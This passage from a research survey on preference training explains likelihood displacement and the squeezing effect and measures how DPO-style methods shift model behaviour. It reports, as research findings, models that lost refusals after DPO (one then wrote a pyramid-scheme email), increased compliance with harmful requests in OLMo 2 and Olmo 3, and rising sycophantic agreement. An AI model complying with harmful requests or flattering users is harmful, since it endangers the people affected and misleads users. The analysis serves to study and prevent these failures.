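Here h^w_k is the hidden state from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h^l_k' is the equivalent for the rejected response. The formula has the same shape as the gradient condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The full theory multiplies each product of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested, so the formula simplifies the theory by setting all of them to 1.

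To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. They then took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of the outcomes. Training on groups with high scores caused severe displacement, while training on those with low scores raised the probability of the chosen responses. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the two responses and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not identify the harmful pairs.

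The score also depends on length. If every token had the same hidden state h, a pair with n_w chosen and n_l rejected tokens would score n_w(n_l − n_w)‖h‖², which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden states vary, but over 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so pairs with longer rejected responses still tend to score higher. One of the highest-scoring pairs for that model has a chosen response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one is a 16-token non-answer. For data where length should not matter, Razin and colleagues use a version that averages the hidden states of each response instead of summing them.

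Training on one preference pair can also lower the probability of the chosen answer on another prompt. For one-token responses, they show that this can happen if the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as all those in their single-token data did. The first pair may reject the token that the second pair chooses. A pair that shares no tokens with the second can also have this effect, because training on it raises the probability of its own chosen token on both prompts. Training on many prompts can therefore worsen displacement even when no two labels conflict.

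### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

To see whether displacement can change a behaviour that developers care about, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline, and used 85% of them (about 370) for training. Each model wrote two responses per prompt at temperature 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

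After one pass of DPO with β = 0.1, they sampled new responses to the training prompts at temperature 0.7 and counted refusals:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The training data contained no requests that the model should answer, so the fall cannot be a side effect of making the model more helpful.

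Both models already refused most of the prompts before training, so the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals for over 70% of prompts. One prompt asks for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original responses briefly decline and offer other help, and the chosen response is simply the one the reward model scored higher. The model can learn to prefer one refusal to the other without continuing to refuse, and after DPO it wrote the email.

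The average log-probability of the refusals in the data fell by 48 nats on Llama and 59 on Gemma. This drop alone cannot explain the change in the refusal rate, because each exact wording had little probability to begin with. The updates must also have lowered the probability of many refusals that were not in the data.

Several checks support the idea that similar pairs caused the fall in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues broke ties at random instead of using the reward model, the results were much the same, so the way the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause. When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped roughly as they had on the full dataset. Training with IPO also lowered refusal rates.

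They then compared DPO on the original data with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term, a remedy that a later section covers. The second used "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled the chosen response as a refusal and the rejected one as a non-refusal, both written by a range of other models. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores:

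| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma (nats) | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama (nats) | Effect on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise, larger than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked best, although it left most of the displacement in place. The refusals in the data became less probable while the model refused more often, so the chosen log-probability is a poor guide to behaviour frequency even in the experiment that made displacement well known. The filtered data differs in that most of its labels concern whether to refuse, because the filter keeps low-scoring pairs, and pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tend to score low.

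The filtered model trained far less than the model that used the full dataset. Five per cent of the data is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset fills about a dozen batches. The comparison did not include a model trained on a random 5% of the pairs. Less training could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but probably not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, though the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

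The learning rates also differed, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the original pairs and 10⁻⁶ for the gold ones. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues tried five rates and used the largest at which the loss still fell over the run. The rate for the original pairs is five times the highest in Meng and colleagues' search for DPO and SimPO. The 41-point fall on Llama thus comes from strong training on a small and unusually repetitive dataset. It shows what can happen when a developer uses preference pairs to reinforce a behaviour the model already has, but it is not an estimate of what happens in a typical run.

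### The squeezing effect

A different explanation considers only the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines where probability goes when training pushes a response down. For a single token, one such step raises every token's score in proportion to its current probability and subtracts a fixed amount from the rejected token's score, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

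Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A large step with a coefficient of 5 raises the scores of the other three by 3.0, 1.5 and 0.45. The new probabilities are 89%, 9.9%, 1.0% and almost zero. The rejected token could lose at most one percentage point, but the most likely token gains 29, nearly all of it from the two tokens in between. This shift towards the most likely token is called the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable, as responses written by another model often are.

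Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the effect to badly applied gradient ascent (updates that deliberately increase the loss on an example). It covers SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, in one framework, since both DPO and GRPO make some responses less likely.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole cause of displacement. They prove that the chosen response never loses probability in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, where responses are one token long and the hidden state is fixed. The upward push on the chosen token and the downward push on the rejected token change the other tokens' scores by equal and opposite amounts. These changes cancel, so the chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's falls, and the rest stay the same. The chosen token can lose probability only if the hidden state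 changes, as it did in the three-token example.

But the proof covers a case that is rare in practice. After two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different hidden states, so the two effects no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing may well contribute in longer responses, though it cannot explain the single-token experiments.

The two accounts also predict different changes in how often a model shows a behaviour. Squeezing makes common outputs more common, so a model that already refuses most of the time should refuse even more. On the hidden-state account, probability can shift to an output that was rare at the start, as when C rose from 6% to 77%. The fall in refusals fits the hidden-state account better. Squeezing may be more relevant when one output becomes dominant, as with the repetitive text discussed in a later section.

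### The 3D-properties and SimPO's gradient

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three tendencies of DPO. The probability of the rejected response falls faster than the probability of the chosen response changes. Training then degrades into only suppressing the rejected response. Eventually both responses lose probability, which spreads to responses outside the preference data.

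The argument uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The derivative for the rejected response is larger than the derivative for the chosen one by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 100 times as large. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit and the derivative for the chosen one approaches zero.

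This imbalance depends on the choice of units. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, so DPO pushes every token in the worked pair with the same strength. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are similar in size, but maintain that the effect still matters for whole responses. DPO's derivatives with respect to its implicit rewards are also balanced, as they are in reward-model training, although Yan and colleagues contrast the two methods on this point. A more important difference is that a reward model's scores do not have to add up to 1, so lowering one score need not raise another.

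For SimPO, they find that the derivative for the rejected response still grows without limit whenever β is smaller than the number of tokens in that response. With β between 2 and 10, this applies to any rejected response longer than ten tokens, so length normalisation does not remove the first tendency.

SimPO's push on the rejected response's log-probability fades slowly. Once the margin is large, the push is proportional to the rejected response's probability raised to the power β/|y_l|. With β = 2, the log-probability of a 40-token response has to fall by 20 nats before the push shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72), and that of a 200-token response has to fall by 100 nats. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the figure is 10 nats at any length. SimPO can therefore keep pushing long rejected responses down well after DPO's push would have faded.

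Yan and colleagues first tested their account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability early in training, then lost it as the two unseen responses rose. The effect was milder when both responses in each pair started out fairly probable, a setup that imitates on-policy data. However, the network was trained on the same few pairs for 500 passes, far more than is normal for a language model.

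They then trained Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the table gives the share with full marks:

| Training data | 13B model | 33B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected response on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen response on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
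| Neither on-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs did best at both model sizes, and the probability of rejected responses also fell most slowly with them. The other options ranked less consistently, with fully off-policy data worst for the 13B model but second best for the 33B model. The 13B model's "on-policy" responses also came from the 33B model, on the grounds that their similar training gave them similar outputs.

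The refusal experiment suggests the opposite, because on-policy pairs caused the damage there and pairs written by other models did not. The two results are compatible if on-policy data helps only when the two responses in a pair differ in the property being labelled. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the best and worst of eight solutions and discarded problems on which all eight were good or all were bad. In the refusal data, most pairs contained two responses of the same kind.

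### When a falling likelihood does harm

A fall in the chosen responses' probability can be harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign for that kind of task. A question such as how to plan a week of exercise has many good answers, so it matters little if the one in the dataset becomes less probable.

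Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a stronger reason not to judge training by the likelihood of the preferred responses. They compared this likelihood with the quality of the model's output and found that neither a higher likelihood nor a wider margin reliably meant better performance, and either could accompany worse results. Higher likelihood went with better recall of factual patterns, while a slightly lower one tended to make outputs more varied and helped on unfamiliar prompts. The likelihood can still fall too far. They suggest watching how much probability the model puts on its few most likely tokens and how evenly it spreads probability among them, because a fall in either measure can be an early sign of worse performance.

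Displacement does harm when probability shifts away from the wanted behaviour as well as from the particular response. This is a serious risk when both responses in a pair show that behaviour, because the label then gives no information about the behaviour and the update may lower the probability of every response that shows it. Harm is also more likely when few answers are acceptable, because almost any probability that leaves them goes to errors. Razin and colleagues suggest that the fall in mathematics scores after DPO, which Meng and colleagues also saw, may be an example.

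Llama's chosen refusals lost probability both when its refusal rate collapsed and when that rate rose, so tracking the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses is not enough to distinguish harmful from harmless displacement.

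## How far training moves a behaviour it is meant to change

In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two refusals, so their labels had little to do with refusing. Four other studies each used pairs meant to change one behaviour: taking a political stance, expressing a requested emotion, interrupting a misunderstanding, or using stock phrases. The behaviour moved in the intended direction in most runs, but rarely by the intended amount.

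### Political stances under DPO, SimPO and PPO

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. The average for each stance is close to how often the model takes it, so a shift of 0.53 means roughly 53 percentage points.

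For the training pairs, a larger model wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it. One version of the dataset marks the supporting response as chosen, and the other reverses every label. The models had already been through SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which left them mostly neutral. On immigration, the stances of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shifted as follows:

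| Chosen stance | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Support | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Support | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Oppose | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Oppose | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Oppose | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |

(The paper's main text describes the 0.46 as a shift in support, but its full results list it under opposition.)

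Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already takes often, but moves it only partway towards a rare one. But opposition to abortion rose by 90 percentage points when it was the chosen stance. It must have started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more, so its odds increased at least 361-fold. Opposition rose by more than 50 points on five of the 11 topics, becoming the majority stance on each.

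DPO's loss gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5, however probable its responses are. This contradicts the paper's explanation of the pattern, which is that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability. The starting frequency matters instead because the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds, so the same preference produces different shifts from different starting points. The shift also depends on the model. On the same immigration pairs, DPO raised Qwen3-4B's support by 56 points, about as much as Llama's, but its opposition by only 16.

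When opposition was the chosen stance, SimPO raised it by no more than four points on any topic in the Llama model. On gender and LGBTQ+ rights, support fell by 15 points and neutral answers rose by 16. SimPO made the rejected stance rarer, but the probability went to neutral answers, which the training pairs were not designed to contain.

The comparison between methods has a serious flaw, because DPO ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times SimPO's rate and ten times the highest that Meng and colleagues tried for either method. DPO's larger shifts may therefore come mostly from larger updates. The shifts stayed much the same when Bhatia and colleagues varied the target margin γ, which counts against their suggestion that the margin limits SimPO's shifts.

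The paper attributes PPO's small shifts to its KL penalty, and PPO also used the lower learning rate. But PPO may not always preserve the original stance. For models whose SFT stage used Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions, the paper reports identical shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B in every cell, so at least one set is probably an error. If the figures are right for either model, PPO raised that model's opposition to immigration by 37 points and DPO raised it by 26.

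The paper also says that a smaller β in DPO reduces the shift by keeping the model closer to the reference. This looks like a slip, because the loss implies the opposite, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the opposite when they measured KL divergence. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own account of PPO, in which a larger penalty keeps the model from moving. The appendix gives only a plot, without numerical values.

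On ordinary preference data, most shifts were small. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback usually take nearly the same stance, which gives training little reason to change it. They write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other methods, but their figures for support show otherwise:

| Topic | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
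| Immigration | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | +0.27 | +0.20 |

A rise of 27 points is notable, especially from data that has little to do with stance. Preference pairs can change a behaviour they do not target, as Olmo 3's rise in sycophantic agreement shows.

### Emotional intensity that falls short

The stance experiment set no target frequency, so its 53-point shift can't be judged too large or too small. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) did set a target. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match a requested emotion, given as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and one for arousal (how activated it is).

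For each prompt and target emotion, the original model wrote several candidate responses. A separate model estimated their valence and arousal, and the chosen response in each pair was the one closer to the target. The gain is the slope of the achieved emotion against the requested one as the request varies from −1 to 1, so a model that followed requests exactly would have a gain of 1. After DPO with β = 0.1, the gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When asked for the most positive tone, the trained model reached a valence of only about 0.19.

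Requested and achieved valence still correlated at 0.94. The model nearly always moved in the right direction, so correlation alone would not have revealed the shortfall. This experiment measures the strength of a behaviour rather than its frequency, but the same shortfall would leave strongly emotional responses rare.

Kim and Khalid attribute the problem to the candidate responses. The most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, about 0.22 from neutral for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Suppose the requested valence is 1 and the candidates score 0, 0.1 and 0.22. The last is closest to the target, so it is preferred in every pair that includes it. A response scoring 0.8 would be far better, but if the model never wrote one, no pair contains it and the loss doesn't include its probability. The researchers also kept only pairs in which one response was more than 0.2 closer to the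 target than the other. Considering valence alone, that leaves one pair in this example, 0.22 against 0.

Training can still change the probability of responses that no pair contains, because the same parameters produce every response. DPO can move a behaviour well beyond its examples, as it did when Geng and colleagues' model used far more bold sections than the responses it was trained on. The difference may be that every pair in that experiment rewarded more bold text, whereas the emotion pairs reward intensity for some requests and restraint for others. The first set of targets came from EmoBank, a corpus of mostly neutral text, so strong emotion was seldom the goal.

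To test their explanation, Kim and Khalid first spread the targets evenly over the whole range. They then also sampled 16 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, to get more extreme responses:

| Training | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Error on EmoBank targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, EmoBank targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.092 |
| Llama, even targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.111 |
| Llama, even targets and wider sampling | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.107 |
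| Qwen3-8B, even targets and wider sampling | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.092 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs, and the other rows come from single runs. Valence improved reliably but remained far below 1. Arousal did not improve on average in the Llama model and varied widely between runs. Even with wider sampling, that model's most extreme candidates averaged only about 0.15. Changing how the model receives the request, by replacing the written target with a learned embedding, did not produce a similar improvement, and valence gain was at most 0.21.

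The evidence suggests that better candidate responses can partly reduce the shortfall, but the design does not separate the effects of temperature and pool size. Part of the shortfall may also come from the measurement, because a scoring model trained on mostly neutral text may rate strong emotion too mildly. The shortfall also appeared with a second scoring model, but all the experiments relied on EmoBank. No human readers rated how emotional the responses seemed.

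### Deciding when to interrupt

Some behaviours should be common in one situation and absent in another. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) used recorded dialogues in which one person guides another along a route, using maps that differ. If one map has two copies of a landmark and the other has one, both people can carry on confidently while meaning different places. The model plays one participant and must decide whether to carry on or intervene, for example by asking a clarifying question.

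The researchers trained on 663 examples and tested on 278. An intervention was warranted in 120 of the test cases (43%), so a perfect model would intervene in exactly those. Their DPO pairs favoured a repair over a simple acknowledgement when the participants had misunderstood each other, and disfavoured needless interventions when they had not.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with DPO three times on the same data, using different random seeds. Their main measure was F1, which is high only when the model makes most of the warranted interventions and few unwarranted ones. F1 ranged from 0.152 to 0.398 across the three runs, with the main run at 0.344. The original model scored 0.410, so even the best DPO run made it slightly worse at the task.

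F1 does not reveal the intervention rate, though. With 120 warranted cases, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct interventions}}{\text{all interventions} + 120}$$

A model could score about 0.344 by intervening 25 times (a rate of 9%) and being right every time, or by intervening 216 times (78%) and being right only 58 times. The spread between seeds is therefore a spread in task performance, and the intervention rate may have varied more or less than that.

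The same formula explains why one variant in the study, Friction Preference Pairing (FPP), scored well by always intervening. FPP prefers whichever response has the higher estimated value as an intervention. After training, it intervened in all 278 cases and was right in 120, which gives an F1 of 240/398, or 0.603. This was the highest F1 of any trained model, so a developer who selected models by F1 alone would have chosen it. A model that intervened at random half the time would score about 0.46, also above every DPO run.

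Zhu and colleagues think the FPP-trained model intervened every time because FPP's pairwise loss ranks responses but gives no absolute signal that an intervention is unnecessary. This fits the earlier analysis of one-sided labels. But standard DPO also uses a pairwise loss, and the model trained with it did not intervene every time, so how they built or weighted FPP's pairs probably mattered as well.

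Two other variants gave steadier results. Friction-Aware Reward (FAR) adds to a reward an estimate of how serious the misunderstanding is, and averaged 0.411 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.023. Friction-Conditioned Trust Region (FTR) trains the model to imitate the recorded response and adds a KL penalty, which it relaxes when the misunderstanding looks serious. FTR averaged 0.430 with a standard deviation of 0.009, while DPO averaged 0.298 with a standard deviation of 0.106. Since FTR does not use preference pairs, its stability may come from imitation and the penalty as much as from the estimate of misunderstanding.

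The models also received a short summary of what their participant could know. Removing this summary lowered F1 by 0.060 for the untrained model but by only 0.014 for the DPO model. DPO seems to have made the model less responsive to the information it needed to decide when to intervene.

### Making stock phrases rarer

Overused phrases are a behaviour that developers know they want to reduce and can count exactly. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in the model's stories, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" removed) about 1,190 times as often.

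Their pairs differ in a single token. A program watches the model write, and when a banned phrase appears, it goes back to the phrase's first token and finds plausible alternatives. The text up to that point becomes the prompt, the phrase's first token becomes the rejected response, and the alternatives become the chosen ones. The researchers trained on these examples with DPO and with their own method, Final Token Preference Optimisation (FTPO). They measured how much rarer the banned phrases became, and had GPT-5 score the writing:

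| Training of Gemma-3-12B | Banned phrases | Reduction | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |

DPO made the phrases much rarer but damaged the rest of the writing. To find where the damage began, Paech and colleagues stopped training at different levels of preference accuracy, the share of examples in which the model favours a chosen token over the rejected one. DPO's writing quality fell sharply once accuracy passed 40%, while FTPO could approach 100% with little loss. The runs in the table had a target of 85% for both methods, so they compare FTPO with DPO at a level where DPO was already damaging the writing.

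Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the comparison with FTPO fairer. With 1,000 banned phrases, DPO at the higher β lost less than 1% in quality, but it reduced the phrases' frequency by only 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

FTPO differs from DPO in when it stops pushing. It works with the token scores from which the model computes probabilities. Let Δ_c be the score of a chosen token c minus the score of the rejected token, and let m be the required lead. The preference part of the loss is

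$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

A chosen token has a weight of zero once its lead reaches m. FTPO also adds two penalties that keep scores near those of the reference model. The penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens starts only after their scores have moved by some amount, while the penalty on the rest of the vocabulary applies to any change.

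DPO measures how far the gap between two tokens has moved since training began, whereas FTPO measures the gap itself. Suppose the first token of a banned phrase starts with a score 3 points above an alternative, which makes it about 20 times as probable. The weight that each method gives the pair then changes as the alternative catches up:

| Position of the alternative | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | FTPO, m = 2 |
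| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points behind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Level | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 points ahead | 0.38 | 0.007 | 0 |

With β = 0.1, DPO still makes large updates on pairs where the alternative is already more probable than the banned token, which is consistent with the damage to the writing. With β = 1, its updates have almost stopped before the alternative becomes more probable, which is consistent with the weaker suppression. FTPO stops updating on a pair once the alternative is about seven times as probable as the banned token.

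FTPO's effect also depends on its settings. When Paech and colleagues raised the cut-off from 2 to 16, banned phrases fell by 98.2%, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. A stronger penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens preserved quality, but banned phrases fell by only 55.9%. They trained only the output layer of Llama-3.3-70B because the model was so prone to damage, and its banned phrases fell by 66.4%.

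None of these reductions brings the phrases down to their rate in human writing. If "heart hammered ribs" became rarer by the average amount, DPO with β = 1.0 would still leave it about 300 times as common as in human text, and FTPO would leave it about 67 times as common. The right frequency also depends on the request, since a story about a tapestry needs the word "tapestry" even if that word is on the banned list.

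### Why the same beta gave such different results

All four studies used β = 0.1 for their main DPO runs, and none chose β to reach a stated frequency. β alone is a poor predictor of how far a behaviour will move. In one run where the chosen responses supported each topic, DPO raised the Llama model's support for abortion by 84 points but lowered its support for racism by 7. Both topics shared the same β, learning rate and seed, so the difference must come from the model's starting behaviour, the preference pairs or how GPT-4o judged the answers.

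The data have to include examples of the behaviour at the intended strength, as the emotion experiment suggests, and examples of situations in which the model should hold back. Changing β cannot make up for missing examples. A higher β protected Gemma's writing, but it also weakened the effect of every preference pair, including pairs the model still ranked wrongly.

Random variation makes all of these effects harder to measure. The error bars in *Antislop* reflect differences among 1,000 outputs, not between training runs, and most rows in the emotion study come from a single run. In the intervention study, changing only the seed moved DPO's F1 by 0.246, almost twice the 0.132 gap between the average scores of DPO and FTR.

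## Behaviours that change without being labelled

Preference training can also change behaviours unintentionally. Longer answers are the best-known case, but ordinary preference data has also shifted models' political stances. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers traced similar changes in formatting, compliance with harmful requests and sycophantic agreement to the preference data. They could identify and remove the pairs responsible for the change in compliance, but they found no such pairs for sycophancy, which seems to come from a slight difference spread across much of the dataset.

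### How a faint difference adds up

A preference label covers a whole response, so DPO rewards whatever the chosen responses have more of. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this effect for a log-linear policy. In this simplified model, a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. The features might include accuracy, length and the number of bold phrases. The margin on a pair is then

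$$m = \beta \sum_k w_k d_k$$

where d_k is how much more of feature k the chosen response has than the rejected one, and w_k is how far training has moved the policy's weight on that feature.

At the start of training, every pair counts equally in DPO's gradient. The first step over the whole dataset therefore changes each w_k in proportion to the average of d_k, whether feature k determined the labels or only correlated with the feature that did.

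The average difference can be too small to notice in any one pair. Suppose that chosen responses have more of some feature than rejected ones, by an average of 0.02 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the chosen response has more of the feature in 50.8% of pairs, and nobody reading the data would see a pattern. But over 125,000 pairs, the differences add up to 2,500 standard deviations, while random variation in the total is only about 350. With 1,000 pairs, the total would be 20 and the random variation about 32, so chance would hide the effect.

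A real network has no fixed list of features, and its later updates depend on which pairs it already ranks well. The calculation still explains why reading a sample of pairs is a poor way to predict what a model will learn from a large dataset.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easy to see and count. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a given format from responses that used it, then asked several judges to choose between the two versions. On 200 pairs per format, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.8% and with a list 75.8%. ArmoRM, the reward model used for Meng and colleagues' later SimPO runs, preferred bold text 98% of the time but was nearly neutral on lists and emojis. In existing preference datasets, people also leaned towards bold text and lists, but not emojis.

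Very little biased data was enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs that favoured lists (0.7% of the data), the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

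Four reward models, three of them deliberately biased, labelled responses for offline DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the responses each reward model scored highest and lowest were used for training. All four trained models used bold text and lists more often than the original model. The original already used both heavily, so not all the formatting in the trained models' answers came from DPO. Formatting also increased with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, so removing the obvious examples did not prevent the increase.

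In iterative DPO, unlike offline DPO, the policy writes new responses after each round and the reward model labels them. Zhang and colleagues report that iterative DPO easily exploits format biases. They argue that repeated labelling can amplify these biases, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. On-policy data therefore don't protect against this problem if the reward model has the bias.

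### An audit of OLMo 2

Zhang and colleagues knew which formats to look for, whereas Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tried to find changes without choosing them in advance. They studied OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3), whose developers released the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO. The data contain 378,341 pairs of responses, written by twenty models and scored by GPT-4o.

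Their method compares internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. When the SFT and DPO models answer the same prompt differently, the researchers feed both answers through the SFT model, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. The resulting vector represents the change in behaviour. They also compute a vector for each preference pair by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, training on that pair probably contributed to the change.

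Xiao and Aranguri computed these similarities for random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, grouped the results, and read each group to see what its examples had in common. They confirmed two harmless changes by sampling. On 500 user prompts, the number of bold markers per response rose from about 1.1 after SFT to 6.1 after DPO. Replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34.

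A third group contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes answered. The DPO model rarely complied with a plain harmful request, but complied more often when the request included a harmless formatting instruction. On 120 such prompts, with 100 responses sampled for each, the 7B model gave a harmful response 7.63% of the time after DPO and almost never after SFT. The 32B model gave one about 25% of the time after DPO. GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

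In the pairs most similar to this change, the chosen response often complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. Some of the labels therefore rewarded compliance directly, although OLMo 2's developers had not intended this. Likelihood displacement is a different problem, in which refusals became less common even when they were the chosen responses.

To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated DPO from the SFT model. In other runs they kept the pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the harmful response rate, which was 7.63% without any change to the data:

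| Pairs changed | Removed, top-ranked | Removed, random | Swapped, top-ranked | Swapped, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, lowered the rate by 63% with little effect on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping their labels lowered it by 78%, but swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered it by 35%, so part of the effect doesn't depend on which pairs are swapped. Both kinds of swap also reduced the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68% and made the model refuse more safe requests.

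The ranking method mattered less when fewer pairs were removed. Removing the 3,000 pairs that a language model rated most toxic gave a lower rate (3.48%) than removing the 3,000 picked by activations. The activation method did better at 30,000 pairs, and it cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the language model.

The lowest rate, 1.17%, came from a cruder change to the data. Xiao and Aranguri found four source models whose responses appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs and removed every pair that included a response from any of these models. This removed far more data than the other interventions, and they did not compare it with removing four models at random.

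On Olmo 3, the same grouping method picked out harmful role-play requests. The rate of harmful responses to those prompts rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. The method selected the prompts because the model's behaviour on them had changed, so these figures do not estimate how often users would see the problem.

### Sycophancy from pairs that show none

Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from about 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and no comparable set of bad labels explains the rise. Blank and colleagues found that the increase persisted after reinforcement learning, when the rate was 33%.

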